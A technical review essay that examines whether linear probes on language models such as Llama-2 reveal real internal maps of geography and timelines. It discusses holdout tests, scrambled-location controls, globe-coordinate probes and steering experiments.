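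The two hypotheses differ in how many numbers the training coordinates must supply. A flat map needs six, while a lookup table needs two per country, or about 500 for 250 countries and territories. The probe on Llama-2-70B has 16,384 weights, more than enough for either, so its score on the countries it was trained on can't distinguish between them.

### Country features that overlap

So far the country features have been independent of each other, but they needn't be. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which hold a quantity. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The input contains only yes-or-no facts, yet the vectors the network learned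 for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. "December" and "January" occur with similar words, so the network can compress the lists better by giving the two months similar vectors.

The same could happen with countries. Suppose the activation for places in Spain has a component of 0.8 along the French direction, and the rest lies along a separate direction. A probe trained on France, Japan and Brazil would start from the average training location, which is in Egypt, and place Spain 80% of the way from there to France. That point is at about 42° north and 7° east, in the sea west of Corsica, which is wrong but much closer to Spain than Egypt is. The probe was trained on no Spanish coordinates, so the information that Spain is near France must have come from the activations.

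Karkada and colleagues work out what shape such overlaps should produce. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places. For evenly spaced places, they prove that each principal component of the word vectors rises and falls across the map like a wave, and that the longest waves are the strongest. The places therefore lie on a curved sheet rather than a plane. For the 48 contiguous US states, which aren't evenly spaced, they find similar long waves in word vectors and in a language model's activations.

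A linear probe can still recover coordinates from a curved sheet by adding up waves. In the simplest case, with positions spread evenly along a line whose ends join, the best weighted sum of the N slowest sine waves has

R² = (6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N²)

This gives an R² of 0.61 for one wave, 0.83 for three and 0.94 for ten. A high R² from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the model's map is flat. Modell's probe for US places looks for any function of location that the activations encode linearly. It found many more than the two that a flat map requires, and the analysis used the top 32. Separate features for the states would also produce many such functions.

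Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture something close to this intermediate picture, a hierarchical mesh in which the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales. In either case the geometry is in the model, but the probe has to learn many more than six numbers to read it.

### Leaving out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by block holdout. For each country, they trained a probe without that country's places and then scored it on those places. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries of death, decades of release and years of publication.

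They scored these tests by proximity error, because an error of 500 kilometres matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. An entity's proximity error is the share of all entities whose predictions land closer to its true position than its own prediction does. It is 0 if no other prediction is closer, and averages 0.5 for random predictions.

They also trained probes without one entity type and tested them on that type, because a probe might use one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes. The table gives the average proximity errors for Llama-2-70B.

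| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block held out | Type in training | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
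| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

When a country is missing from the probe's training data, the error for its places more than doubles, from 0.071 to 0.170 for Llama-2-7B, but stays well below 0.5. Using a larger model doesn't help much. Plots of the predictions show that the probe usually put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probe extracts features the model has learned, but memorizes the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones.

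The comparison with 0.5 is too generous, however. A probe that relies on separate country features doesn't scatter a missing country at random but puts it near the average location, and this already beats 0.5. If places are spread evenly over a disc and all the other predictions are exact, guessing the centre gives an average proximity error of about 0.29. For dates spread evenly along a line, the figure is 0.375. The world result of 0.164 is still clearly better than guessing the centre would be on an evenly filled map, but by a smaller margin than it seems. The New York result of 0.433 is hardly better than chance by any standard. (When the predictions bunch together, as they do there, guessing the centre scores closer to 0.5.)

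The world result could also be explained by activations that encode a place's continent. Suppose the activations show which fifth of the world a place is in, and the probe puts a missing country at the centre of that fifth. On average, about half the places in that fifth would be closer to the true location than the centre is, so the proximity error would be roughly 0.1. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, some of which cross country borders, could explain their results.

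The memorized conversion is also hard to reconcile with a flat map. Converting a flat map takes only six numbers, and leaving out one country would barely change them because tens of thousands of other places remain. The error for the missing country should therefore hardly rise. Since it rises more than that, either the conversion is more complicated, as it would be for a curved sheet, or the probe gets its predictions partly from a map and partly from country features. If 60% of each coordinate's distance from the average came from a map and 40% from the country feature, predictions for a missing country would lose the 40%. Australia would be placed in the Indian Ocean, 60% of the way from the average location, in Egypt, to its true position. Overlapping features produce the same pattern, as with Spain.

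Holding out a century barely reduces the probe's accuracy on dates, but this test is easier for dates than for places. The missing century is only one of about 29 on the timeline, and the probe has trained on the centuries before and after it. If figures from the missing century have activations similar to those of their near contemporaries, the probe will misdate them by only a century or so, which adds little to the proximity error.

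The entity-type results suggest that the same directions work for cities, lakes and buildings. Songs, films and books are the main exception, but the probe still ranked works of the held-out type well by date. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the error to a constant offset, since the types aren't evenly distributed over time. But a lookup table from countries to coordinates would also pass this test, because when all the lakes are held out, the French cities are still in the training data, and a French lake has the same country feature as a French city.

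### Leaving out a continent

Holding out larger regions makes the test harder. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn and computed a single R² over all the held-out predictions. Every representation did worse than guessing the mean coordinates of the held-out places. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. R² for Pythia-2.8B and the static vectors ranged from −0.52 to −0.03 for latitude and from −0.94 to −0.68 for longitude. When the Americas were held out, Llama-2-7B's median longitude error was 152 degrees, about the difference in longitude between Chicago and Afghanistan.

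These scores look worse than they are, because that mean includes places left out of the probe's training data. If a probe is trained without one of five equally large continents, its fallback is to predict the average of the other four, which is 1.25 times as far from the missing continent as the average of all five. Its squared error is therefore 1.56 times as large, and R² would be −0.56 if all the variance lay between continents. The Americas have about three-tenths of the places, so the squared error there would be about twice as large. Llama-2-7B's longitude score is close to what a probe would get by predicting the training average for every place.

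A few results suggest that some latitude information carries over. With Asia missing, Llama-2-7B's median latitude error was 6.5 degrees, compared with 12.0 for GloVe word vectors. But with the Americas missing, it did worse than GloVe, at 26.6 degrees against 19.1.

A linear probe on a flat map of the world should have passed this test, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that the probe on Llama-2-7B just reads off such a map. It is weaker evidence about a curved sheet, because weights that add up waves correctly over four continents can be badly wrong on the fifth, where the waves take combinations of values that weren't in the probe's training data. A large error also doesn't show that the activations contain no information about the missing places. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which trains small models on an artificial world, uses a similar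 test on a group of newly added cities called Atlantis. It interprets a large error as a sign that the model encodes the new cities in a different subspace, along different directions from the old ones. The activations in Llama-2-7B could likewise contain a good, separate map of the Americas that a probe trained on other continents can't read.

For dates, Barenholtz used five periods with equal numbers of historical figures. The three middle periods each span more than 200 years and have training data on both sides. Llama-2-7B's median errors on them were 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 under a random split. The error rose to 509 years on the earliest period and 337 on the latest, so the probe can fill a gap in the timeline much better than it can extend the timeline. GloVe could also fill the gaps, with errors of 156 to 183 years in the middle periods compared with 174 under a random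 split, which means that filling a gap doesn't require anything beyond word associations.

### Taking the country out of the activations

Barenholtz also tried the opposite approach, keeping all the countries but removing what identifies them. He fitted a linear map from one-hot country labels to the activations and subtracted the map's predictions. In effect, this subtracts each country's average activation from all its places. He then trained a new probe on what remained, and R² fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less for both coordinates.

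A perfect map would have failed in the same way, so this result doesn't prove that the probe had been using only country membership. Once every country has the same average activation, a linear probe has to give every country the same average prediction. It can then explain only the variance within countries, which limits R² to 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude.

The more informative result is how well the new probe orders places within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders.

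| Activations | Latitude, before | Latitude, after | Longitude, before | Longitude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of the variance within countries. That variance is 4% of the total, so the correlation accounts for about 0.01 of the total, which agrees with the R² that Barenholtz found. A model with only independent country features would have had a correlation of zero within countries. The correlations are higher after the removal, probably because the original probe's weights mostly served to get countries right. When such a probe wrongly places a French town in Belgium, it also disturbs the order of towns within France.

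So Llama-2-7B does represent something about location within countries, but the probe could still be using a lookup table, with states and provinces in place of countries. Separate features for states and provinces would survive the removal of country averages, and the probe could learn a location for each of them from the training places. The pooled correlation also gives most weight to large countries, because their places vary most in latitude and longitude, and knowing the state or province helps most in those countries. Training the within-country probe on some countries and testing it on others would help separate the two explanations. The probe would still work in a new country if it had found a direction that means "further north" everywhere, but not if it had only learned where each province is.

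Removing the century lowered R² for historical figures from 0.78 to 0.00, and the correlation within centuries was only 0.13. Less than 1% of the variance in year of death lies within centuries, so learning the order within a century would barely improve a probe's fit on this dataset, and there is hardly any sign that the probe learned it.

### Giving whole countries arbitrary locations

A country-level control moves whole countries to false locations, instead of giving each place its own false coordinates.

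1. Compute the centre of each country, then assign each country the centre of another at random.
2. Shift all the places in a country by the same amount, so that the layout within the country stays the same. Some longitudes will go beyond 180 degrees, which doesn't matter to a linear probe.
3. Train one probe on the true world and one on the scrambled world, with the same places and the same λ. Score both on held-out places in familiar countries.
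4. Repeat this with some countries left out of training altogether, and score both probes on those.

Exchanging countries with similar numbers of places is best, because otherwise the variance depends heavily on where the United States ends up.

The hypotheses predict different scores. The table assumes 250 countries of equal size and a light penalty. "Sheet" means a curved sheet made of r waves.

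| R² | Flat map only | Separate country features only | Sheet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar countries, true world | Near 1 | About 0.96 | High |
| Familiar countries, scrambled world | About 0.01 | About 0.96 | About r/249 |
| New countries, true world | Near 1 | Zero or below | Lower than for familiar countries |
| New countries, scrambled world | Zero or below | Zero or below | Zero or below |

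The values for familiar countries in the scrambled world follow from the d/n rule for arbitrary coordinates, applied to countries instead of individual entities. A flat map has two components to fit 250 arbitrary locations, which gives 2/249, or about 0.01. A sheet with 50 waves would reach 0.2, and one with 249 or more could fit any arrangement of the countries.

Real activations almost certainly contain country features, whether or not they contain a map. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 components, so a probe can probably send the 250 country averages to any positions. A high score in the scrambled world would therefore show that the probe can supply the geometry, but not that it did so in the true world. A gap between the scores in the true and scrambled worlds would be more informative. If neighbouring countries have similar activations, the probe has to separate them in the scrambled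 world, which takes large weights. The gap should then widen as the penalty increases or as the number of training places per country falls. If country features are independent, there should be no gap at any setting.

On held-out countries, the scrambled score can't be positive on average, just as with arbitrary coordinates for held-out places. The baseline for the true score should be guessing the training average, and how the score changes as more countries are held out tells us more than any single score. With a flat map, a handful of training countries would work nearly as well as 249. With a sheet of r waves, the probe would need at least about r countries. With a lookup table, it would fail on new countries however many it had trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time, which gives only the first point on this curve.

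Moving whole regions instead of countries would address the possibility, not yet ruled out, that the activations contain only a hierarchy of region and country features. The researcher scrambles the regions, keeps each country's position within its region, and leaves some countries out of training. If the activations contain only those features, the probe will put a new country at the centre of its region, and will do this equally well in the true and scrambled worlds. If they contain a map, the probe should place new countries more accurately in the true world. The test needs about twenty regions rather than five continents, because two map coordinates can already fit half the variance of five arbitrary locations.

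No one appears to have run this control on places or dates. Liétard and colleagues instead permuted coordinates among individual cities. The closest published test is in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (2020), by Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues. They trained a probe to turn a language model's activation for a caption word, such as "cat", into the features that a vision system computes for the matching part of the photograph. As a control, they permuted whole categories, so that "cat" always went with pictures of dogs, and "dog" with pictures of trees. They trained on 1,400 categories and held out 200 others.

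The score is how often the closest picture to the probe's output belongs to the assigned category.

| Categories | True pairing, BERT | Permuted pairing | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 41% | 1% |
| New | 88% | 3% | 6% |

The 41% shows that this probe can learn a good part of an arbitrary arrangement on its own. But the true arrangement was much easier to learn, and the probe generalized to new categories almost perfectly when trained on it. A lookup table of categories couldn't have done that, so the activations must share some structure with the pictures, even if it is only that similar things have similar vectors. We don't know whether the same would hold for countries, but the drop in the block holdout suggests that a probe would generalize less well to new countries than to new object categories.

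Patel and Pavlick ran a comparable test by prompting a GPT model instead of training a probe, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts. They gave the model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. When they rotated the whole colour space, which changed the name of every code but kept the relations between colours, the right name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time, as often as with the true names. When they permuted the names at random, this fell to 13%. Rotating the world map would not test an unpenalized linear probe, because the probe can fit a rotated map exactly as well as the original by changing its weights. A test of such a probe has to scramble the map in a way that breaks the relations between countries.

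### A globe from the same activations

A flat map puts Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges, although they are neighbours. In jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, the probe's targets are instead the three coordinates of each place on a sphere:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

The post used Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of world places and activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a held-out 20% of the places, the predicted positions were on average 535 miles (about 860 kilometres) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. jacob_drori also reproduced the flat map, and concluded that language models contain a good linear representation of both an atlas and a globe.

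For a linear probe, latitude and longitude aren't interchangeable with the globe coordinates x, y and z. If places were spread evenly around the equator and the activations contained only longitude, the probe couldn't predict x, because x is the same for 60° east and 60° west and so has no linear relation to longitude. If the activations contained only x, y and z, the best linear prediction of longitude would use only y, which is a single wave in longitude, and would have an R² of 0.61. Real places are unevenly spread, which changes these limits, but activations from which a linear probe can predict both sets of coordinates well must contain more than either set alone.

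Country features would be enough for both probes to succeed. The probe would learn three numbers per country for the globe and two for the atlas, and it could fit a cylinder or a scrambled world equally well. The post also left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country, so the remaining places are those where a country lookup table would work best. Wave features would also be enough, since x and y are slow waves around the globe. The success of both probes therefore shows that a linear probe can take on the shape of its targets if the activations are rich enough, not that the model has two maps.

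The same objection applies to *More than Correlation* (2023), which trained linear probes on smaller models to minimize geographic distance instead of errors in latitude and longitude. The held-out error was again low, which the paper presents as evidence that the activations encode the geometry of the world and not just two coordinates. But changing the loss only changes how much each error counts in training, and a probe that had learned only one location per country would do well under either loss.

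The usual forward R² measures how well activations predict positions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) distinguishes this from reverse R², which measures how well positions predict activations and gives a better idea of the representation's shape. In one of its experiments, a grid of positions formed a plane in the activations of a trained network and a curved surface in those of a network with random weights. Forward R² is high for both shapes, but reverse R² is high only for the plane.

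If the activations contained 250 independent country features of equal strength, latitude and longitude would explain less than 1% (about 2/249) of the variance between countries, even though forward R² would be 0.96. If the activations contained only a flat map, latitude and longitude would explain all of that variance. Language model activations contain much besides location, so it makes sense to run this test on country averages and look only at the differences between them. A researcher could then check whether x, y and z explain more of those differences than latitude and longitude do, allowing for the extra coordinate.

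A simpler check is to compare places on either side of a flat map's edge in the Pacific. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees of longitude apart on a globe but about 350 on a flat map, so their activations should be similar if the model represents longitude as a circle. Feuerstein and colleagues looked for such a circle in text embeddings and found a correlation of 0.93 in one of their comparisons, which they take as a sign that the model may represent longitude this way. But the text they embedded for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States".

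## Recovering the map with less supervision, and checking that the model uses it

A probe needs only six numbers to convert a flat map in the activations into latitude and longitude, but a linear probe on Llama-2-7B fits more than 8,000. The extra weights could let the probe create a layout of its own. Researchers can reduce the number of weights the probe must fit by choosing directions in the activations without using the coordinates. They can also build a whole layout first and use the true map only at the end.

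### Probes on the strongest components

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on the strongest principal components have less to fit, because finding the components doesn't require the places' coordinates. With k components, the probe fits k weights and a constant for latitude and the same for longitude, so with twelve components it fits 26 numbers for the whole world.

As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R², which they attributed to the extra weights needed to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. They also found that the first several components mostly separated entity types, which would explain why a few components aren't enough.

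The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because R² is on a squared scale. For a well-calibrated probe, R² is roughly the square of the ordinary correlation between predicted and true values, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of 0.49. Spearman correlations are usually close to ordinary ones, so they will be higher than R² even if there is nothing to convert. Comparing R² with the squared Spearman correlation would show whether any gap remains.

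A small number of components is more useful as evidence about where the geometry came from. By the d/n rule, twelve components can fit only about 5% of the variance if 250 countries have arbitrary locations. A high score from twelve components therefore couldn't come from a lookup table of countries. It could come from a table of a dozen regions, so it needs a control that scrambles whole regions. Barenholtz's 300 components outnumber the countries, so a probe could use them to put each country anywhere.

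In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) needed fewer directions because they used the labels to find them. Their method, partial least squares (PLS), finds directions along which the activations vary with the target. For each property, they used 1,000 well-known entities, with the model's own answer to a question such as when Karl Popper was born as the target. On Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, seven directions gave an R² of 0.91 for birth year.

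They contrast their 2 to 17 directions with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark needed, and infer that the representation is simpler than it had seemed. I don't think the counts are comparable.

PLS uses the labels to compute all 5,120 numbers in every direction, and an ordinary linear probe already needs only one direction per coordinate, its list of weights. PLS therefore needs a control with shuffled labels. Heinzerling and Inui ran one and found no predictive directions.

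### Layouts that meet the true map only at the end

An older approach uses no probe. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, started from the idea that newspapers mention nearby cities in similar contexts. They took paragraphs from three American newspapers of the mid-1990s and used latent semantic analysis, an early way of making static word vectors, to turn each word into a vector of 300 numbers. They then measured how similar the vectors were for every pair among 50 large US cities. From these similarities, they laid the cities out on a plane using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together.

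They used the true map only after this step, when they shifted, rotated and rescaled the layout to fit it as well as possible. This fit takes four numbers. The table gives the correlations with the true positions.

| Newspaper | First axis with longitude | Second axis with latitude | Whole layout with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
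| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The layouts explain 28%, 8% and 18% of the variance (the squares of the values in the last column). A random layout of 50 cities would explain about 2% after the same alignment. The newspapers therefore contain some geography that did not come from a probe, but the layouts are poor maps.

A layout derived from text doesn't fix absolute locations or distinguish north from south or east from west, as Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, so the alignment still has to supply this information. The researcher also chooses the cities, the measure of similarity and the number of dimensions. Shuffling the city names over the finished layout and aligning it again shows how good a fit the alignment can produce by chance. Shuffling only within regions, such as the West or the Northeast, shows whether the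 layout captures anything about where cities lie within their regions.

One comparison in *More than Correlation* needs no alignment. For 100 countries, Chen and colleagues compared distances between activations in GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with distances on the ground. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.20 and 0.21, depending on the measure of distance. This means that, given one country and two others, the one with the closer activations was also closer on the ground about 60% of the time.

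A low score of this kind doesn't show that the map is missing. Distances between activations reflect every difference between two countries, including language, wealth and the spelling of their names, and location may be only a small part. Researchers use a supervised probe because it can ignore the other differences.

### Learning the target along with the probe

Modell's Manifold Probe is still supervised, but it searches for the functions of location or date that a linear probe can read best, rather than fixing in advance which function the activations should encode. For dates, it works as follows.

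1. Find a function f of the date, and a weighted sum of the activation, that agree as closely as possible on the training data. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise a function that is zero everywhere would agree perfectly with weights of zero.
2. Find the next-best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue in this way.
3. For each function, use regression to find the direction in which the activations move as its value changes.
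4. For any date, multiply each direction by the value of its function and add up the results. This gives a point in the space of activations.

As the date runs from 1950 to 2020, the point traces a curve. For places, the same procedure gives a sheet. The first step minimizes

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·aᵢ − b)² + λ_w × (sum of squared weights) + λ_f × (roughness of f)

where zᵢ is the date of work i and aᵢ its activation. Roughness is the squared second derivative of f, added up over all dates, so the last term discourages functions that bend sharply.

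Modell applied this to Llama-2-7B using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, training on half of each set. For release dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, which supports the usual choice of target. Rotating the top five functions to make each as localized as possible gave functions that roughly separate the decades, with held-out R² between 0.34 and 0.44.

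For places, the most readable function had a higher held-out R² than latitude or longitude, and the top three scored well above the rest. After a similar rotation of the top 32, many functions picked out individual states. So latitude and longitude are not the most natural coordinates for what the probe reads.

### How much freedom the splines add

Modell builds each f from splines, smooth bumps that each cover a short stretch of time or a small area, using about 280 for dates and up to 3,200 for places (a 40-by-80 grid). These splines give the probe many more ways to match arbitrary labels, because it can now adjust the target as well as the weights.

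Statistics has a formula for the best possible match between two random sets of predictors. With n training entities, d activation components and m splines, and no penalties, the expected training R² of the best function on arbitrary labels is about

[√((m/n)(1 − d/n)) + √((d/n)(1 − m/n))]²

With a fixed target, it is just d/n.

| Data | n | d | m | Fixed target | Best learned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
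| Release dates | 14,751 | 4,096 | 280 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| US places | 8,690 | 4,096 | 3,200 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Some of the splines for places lie over the sea or over Canada and Mexico. If only 2,000 were usable, the last figure would still be 0.90. So an unpenalized Manifold Probe could find a function of arbitrary US locations that it fits almost perfectly in training. Modell's penalties reduce this overfitting, and the scores come from held-out entities, where memorizing arbitrary labels doesn't help. Modell also warns that the method assumes many more examples than activation components, and recommends first reducing the activations to principal components when data are scarce. The US training set has only about twice as many places as activation components.

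Held-out scores don't remove the splines' other freedom, which is to follow state borders. Scrambling the states is a less useful control here than for an ordinary probe, because the splines can undo much of the scrambling. If Texas and Ohio trade places, f can take its old Texas values at Texas's new location. R² might hardly fall, even if the activations contained a true map. But the functions would have to become much rougher, so we should compare roughness at a given R² between the true and scrambled worlds.

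### Decoding, representation and use

Three claims about a model and a coordinate are easily confused. The coordinate can be decoded if a probe trained with labels predicts it for held-out entities. The model represents the coordinate if the activations themselves have a structure that matches the layout of places or dates. The model uses it if changing that structure changes the output in the way a different place or date should. Controls on the probe help test the first two claims, but only experiments on the model can establish the third.

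Gurnee and Tegmark's first evidence of use came from single neurons. A neuron in a transformer layer computes a weighted sum of the activation, much as a linear probe does, then adds its output back to the activation along its own direction. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights resembled the probe's. One of these, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Its weights were learned from text alone, so they can't have come from the probe's coordinates.

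That is good evidence that the model itself computes something closely related to time. It is weaker evidence for a timeline or a map, because the probe selected these few neurons from about 350,000, and a neuron for a broad category can also correlate with a coordinate. For example, any neuron that responds to Asian places will correlate with longitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set individual neurons to zero and listed the ten passages where this most worsened the model's prediction of the next token. For one space neuron, seven of the ten tokens to be predicted were codes for tropical climates, and in the worst case the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of what it had been. For another space neuron, the token was "Europe" in five of the ten passages. These neurons clearly affect geographical predictions, but a feature for tropical climates or for Europe would do the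 same. For neuron 3610, most of the tokens were parts of titles and names, and only two were parts of years.

Fixing that neuron's output at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, while doing the same to nine other neurons from the same layer did not. This shows that the neuron can influence the date the model predicts, though the test covered only three examples.

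### Moving a place or a date inside the model

In *More than Correlation*, Chen and colleagues had tried to change GPT-Neo's representation of where cities are. They gave the model prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of", with the city's district added. At layer 12, they adjusted the city's activation in 80 small steps to move a probe's prediction towards the true location or away from it. The table shows the effect on the model's next-word prediction. The logit is the model's raw score for the correct country, before it converts scores into probabilities.

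| Change in | Moving towards the true place | Moving away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.50 |
| Correct country in top five | +0.0035 | −0.70 |
| Logit of correct country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was tiny because the model was already near its best. The collapse in the other direction is hard to interpret, because moving away from a place has no natural end point. After 80 steps, the activation may have been unlike anything the model normally produces. A more specific test moved Tokyo's represented location to Buenos Aires and read the country with a classifier trained on the model's last layer. The scores of South American countries rose and those of Asian countries fell, but not enough to change the answer.

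*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes this experiment as varying how closely the activations correspond to real geography. It also notes that Chen and colleagues tested only the correspondence with real space. Moving cities around in a layout derived from word statistics might have had a similar effect.

Heinzerling and Inui had more success with dates. They added varying amounts of a PLS direction to the activations of 100 held-out entities, in five neighbouring layers about 30% of the way through Llama-2-13B. As the amount increased, the model's answer for Popper's year of birth moved from 1902 to 1929 and then to later years. The average rank correlation between the amount added and the answer was 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude.

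These directions were not specific to one property. Adding the birth-year direction also shifted answers about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That might be reasonable, since a later birth should mean a later death. But the average side effect across properties was 0.58, and in Llama-2-7B it was 0.53 against an intended effect of 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a shared direction for the size of a number. If so, adding a "longitude" direction might partly just make the model answer with a larger number.

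In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models for comparisons instead of numbers, such as whether one person was born before another. In Llama-3-8B, they shifted the second entity's representation along its first PLS direction and counted how many answers flipped between yes and no. For births and deaths, this flipped many more answers than a random direction did. For latitude the gap was small, but the model was right on only 56% of latitude comparisons even with the best prompt. Their measure counts flips either way. A stricter measure would count only flips consistent with the shift, since moving a person's birth later should never change that person from "born after" to "born before".

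Modell's steering test for release dates is the most specific of these. For each of 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade, Modell took the point on the fitted curve for a chosen year, multiplied it by 100, and added it to the activation at the last token of the title. Modell repeated this for 70 target years at each of 32 layers and measured the probability that the model would answer within two years of the target. A vector that merely disrupted the model would do poorly on this measure.

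The steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's true decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model still almost always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Probe scores stay high through the later layers, even though steering there has no effect. By then, the model has probably already copied the relevant information from the title to later tokens, so a probe can still read the date at the title, but changing it there no longer affects the answer. Similarly, *Time in the Residual Stream* reports that the attention heads that represent a time horizon most strongly are almost entirely different from those that affect the output.

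Steering may not need the curve. *Time in the Residual Stream* compared straight and curved paths between short and long horizons in seven models, each with explicit and implicit cues. In nine of the fourteen cases, the two paths scored practically the same on a measure of how natural the resulting states were. That measure doesn't test whether the models' answers changed correctly.

Interventions on positions described in the prompt have also worked. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that removing the most important spatial features from a Qwen model lowered accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks, while removing other features had a negligible effect. Tehenan and colleagues steered a model's answers about where one object lies relative to another, but they added their vector just before the model answered, so it might only have made the word "left" or "right" more likely.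 Neither experiment tests stored knowledge of where cities are.

### Why removing one direction is not a test of necessity

A common alternative to steering is to delete the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the model gets worse. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, because the activation can store it in more than one place. *Refit the Probe* shows this with an activation that stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first component. Deleting that component leaves (0, y), so the information remains and a new probe can read it from the second. Whether the model gets worse depends on which component its later layers read.

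The same thing happened in small trained networks, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has an odd number of ones. In 58 of 60 cases, a probe refitted after the deletion was within 0.02 of its original accuracy. Deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by almost a third, although the information was still fully readable. The models' accuracy on the odd-or-even task barely changed.

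The proposed remedy is to delete a direction, refit the probe, delete the new direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The control is to delete the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance when the probes' directions were deleted, compared with 2% and 1% for random directions. A probe could usually still beat chance after 256 deletions, so these figures may understate how much accuracy the models would lose if the information were removed completely.

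There is a shorter way to block linear probes for coordinates. Let c be the list of covariances between each activation component and latitude. Deleting the direction c leaves every component uncorrelated with latitude, so no linear probe can predict latitude better than guessing the mean, apart from sampling error. In the example, c points along (1, 1), and deleting it removes both copies at once. The probe's weights usually point in a different direction, because they also depend on how the components correlate with each other. Deleting the plane spanned by the covariances with latitude and longitude would block linear probes for both coordinates.

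Even this wouldn't establish necessity. Removing two directions from thousands leaves the countries distinguishable, so an MLP probe could still learn their locations, and the model's later layers might recover them too. If the model did get worse, it might be because it lost something correlated with latitude, such as climate. Steering avoids the problem of leftover copies, but it might change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, as an intervention did in earlier work that *Refit the Probe* cites.

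### Marcus's objection and the reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. He argued that a correlation with location is not a model of location, and pointed out that their world map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic. He also noted that researchers, including Louwerse and Zwaan, had extracted rough geography from text long before large language models. His collaborator Ernie Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the model uses the map, its answer should contain the same error. Davis bet "very long odds" that it wouldn't.

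Predictions that put cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence against an accurate map in the model than they seem. When a regression has an R² of 0.91, its predictions are, on average, about 9% closer to the mean than the true values. If the mean longitude is near zero, the probe will put places at New York's longitude of 74° west at about 67° west on average, more than 500 kilometres out to sea. This can happen even if the model hasn't misplaced them. Davis's test could also fail when the model uses an accurate map, because the error might be only in the probe.

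The interventions on dates are the strongest reply to Marcus. Modell could move the model's answer towards a chosen year, and El-Shangiti and colleagues could change its answers to comparisons by shifting one person's date. Neither would have worked on a correlation that the model doesn't use. The reply is much weaker for places, because the attempt to move Tokyo to Argentina failed, the effect on longitude was modest, and the answers about latitude were nearly random. Even successful steering doesn't show that the model has a map, since a model with a separate feature for each decade or country could also respond to it.

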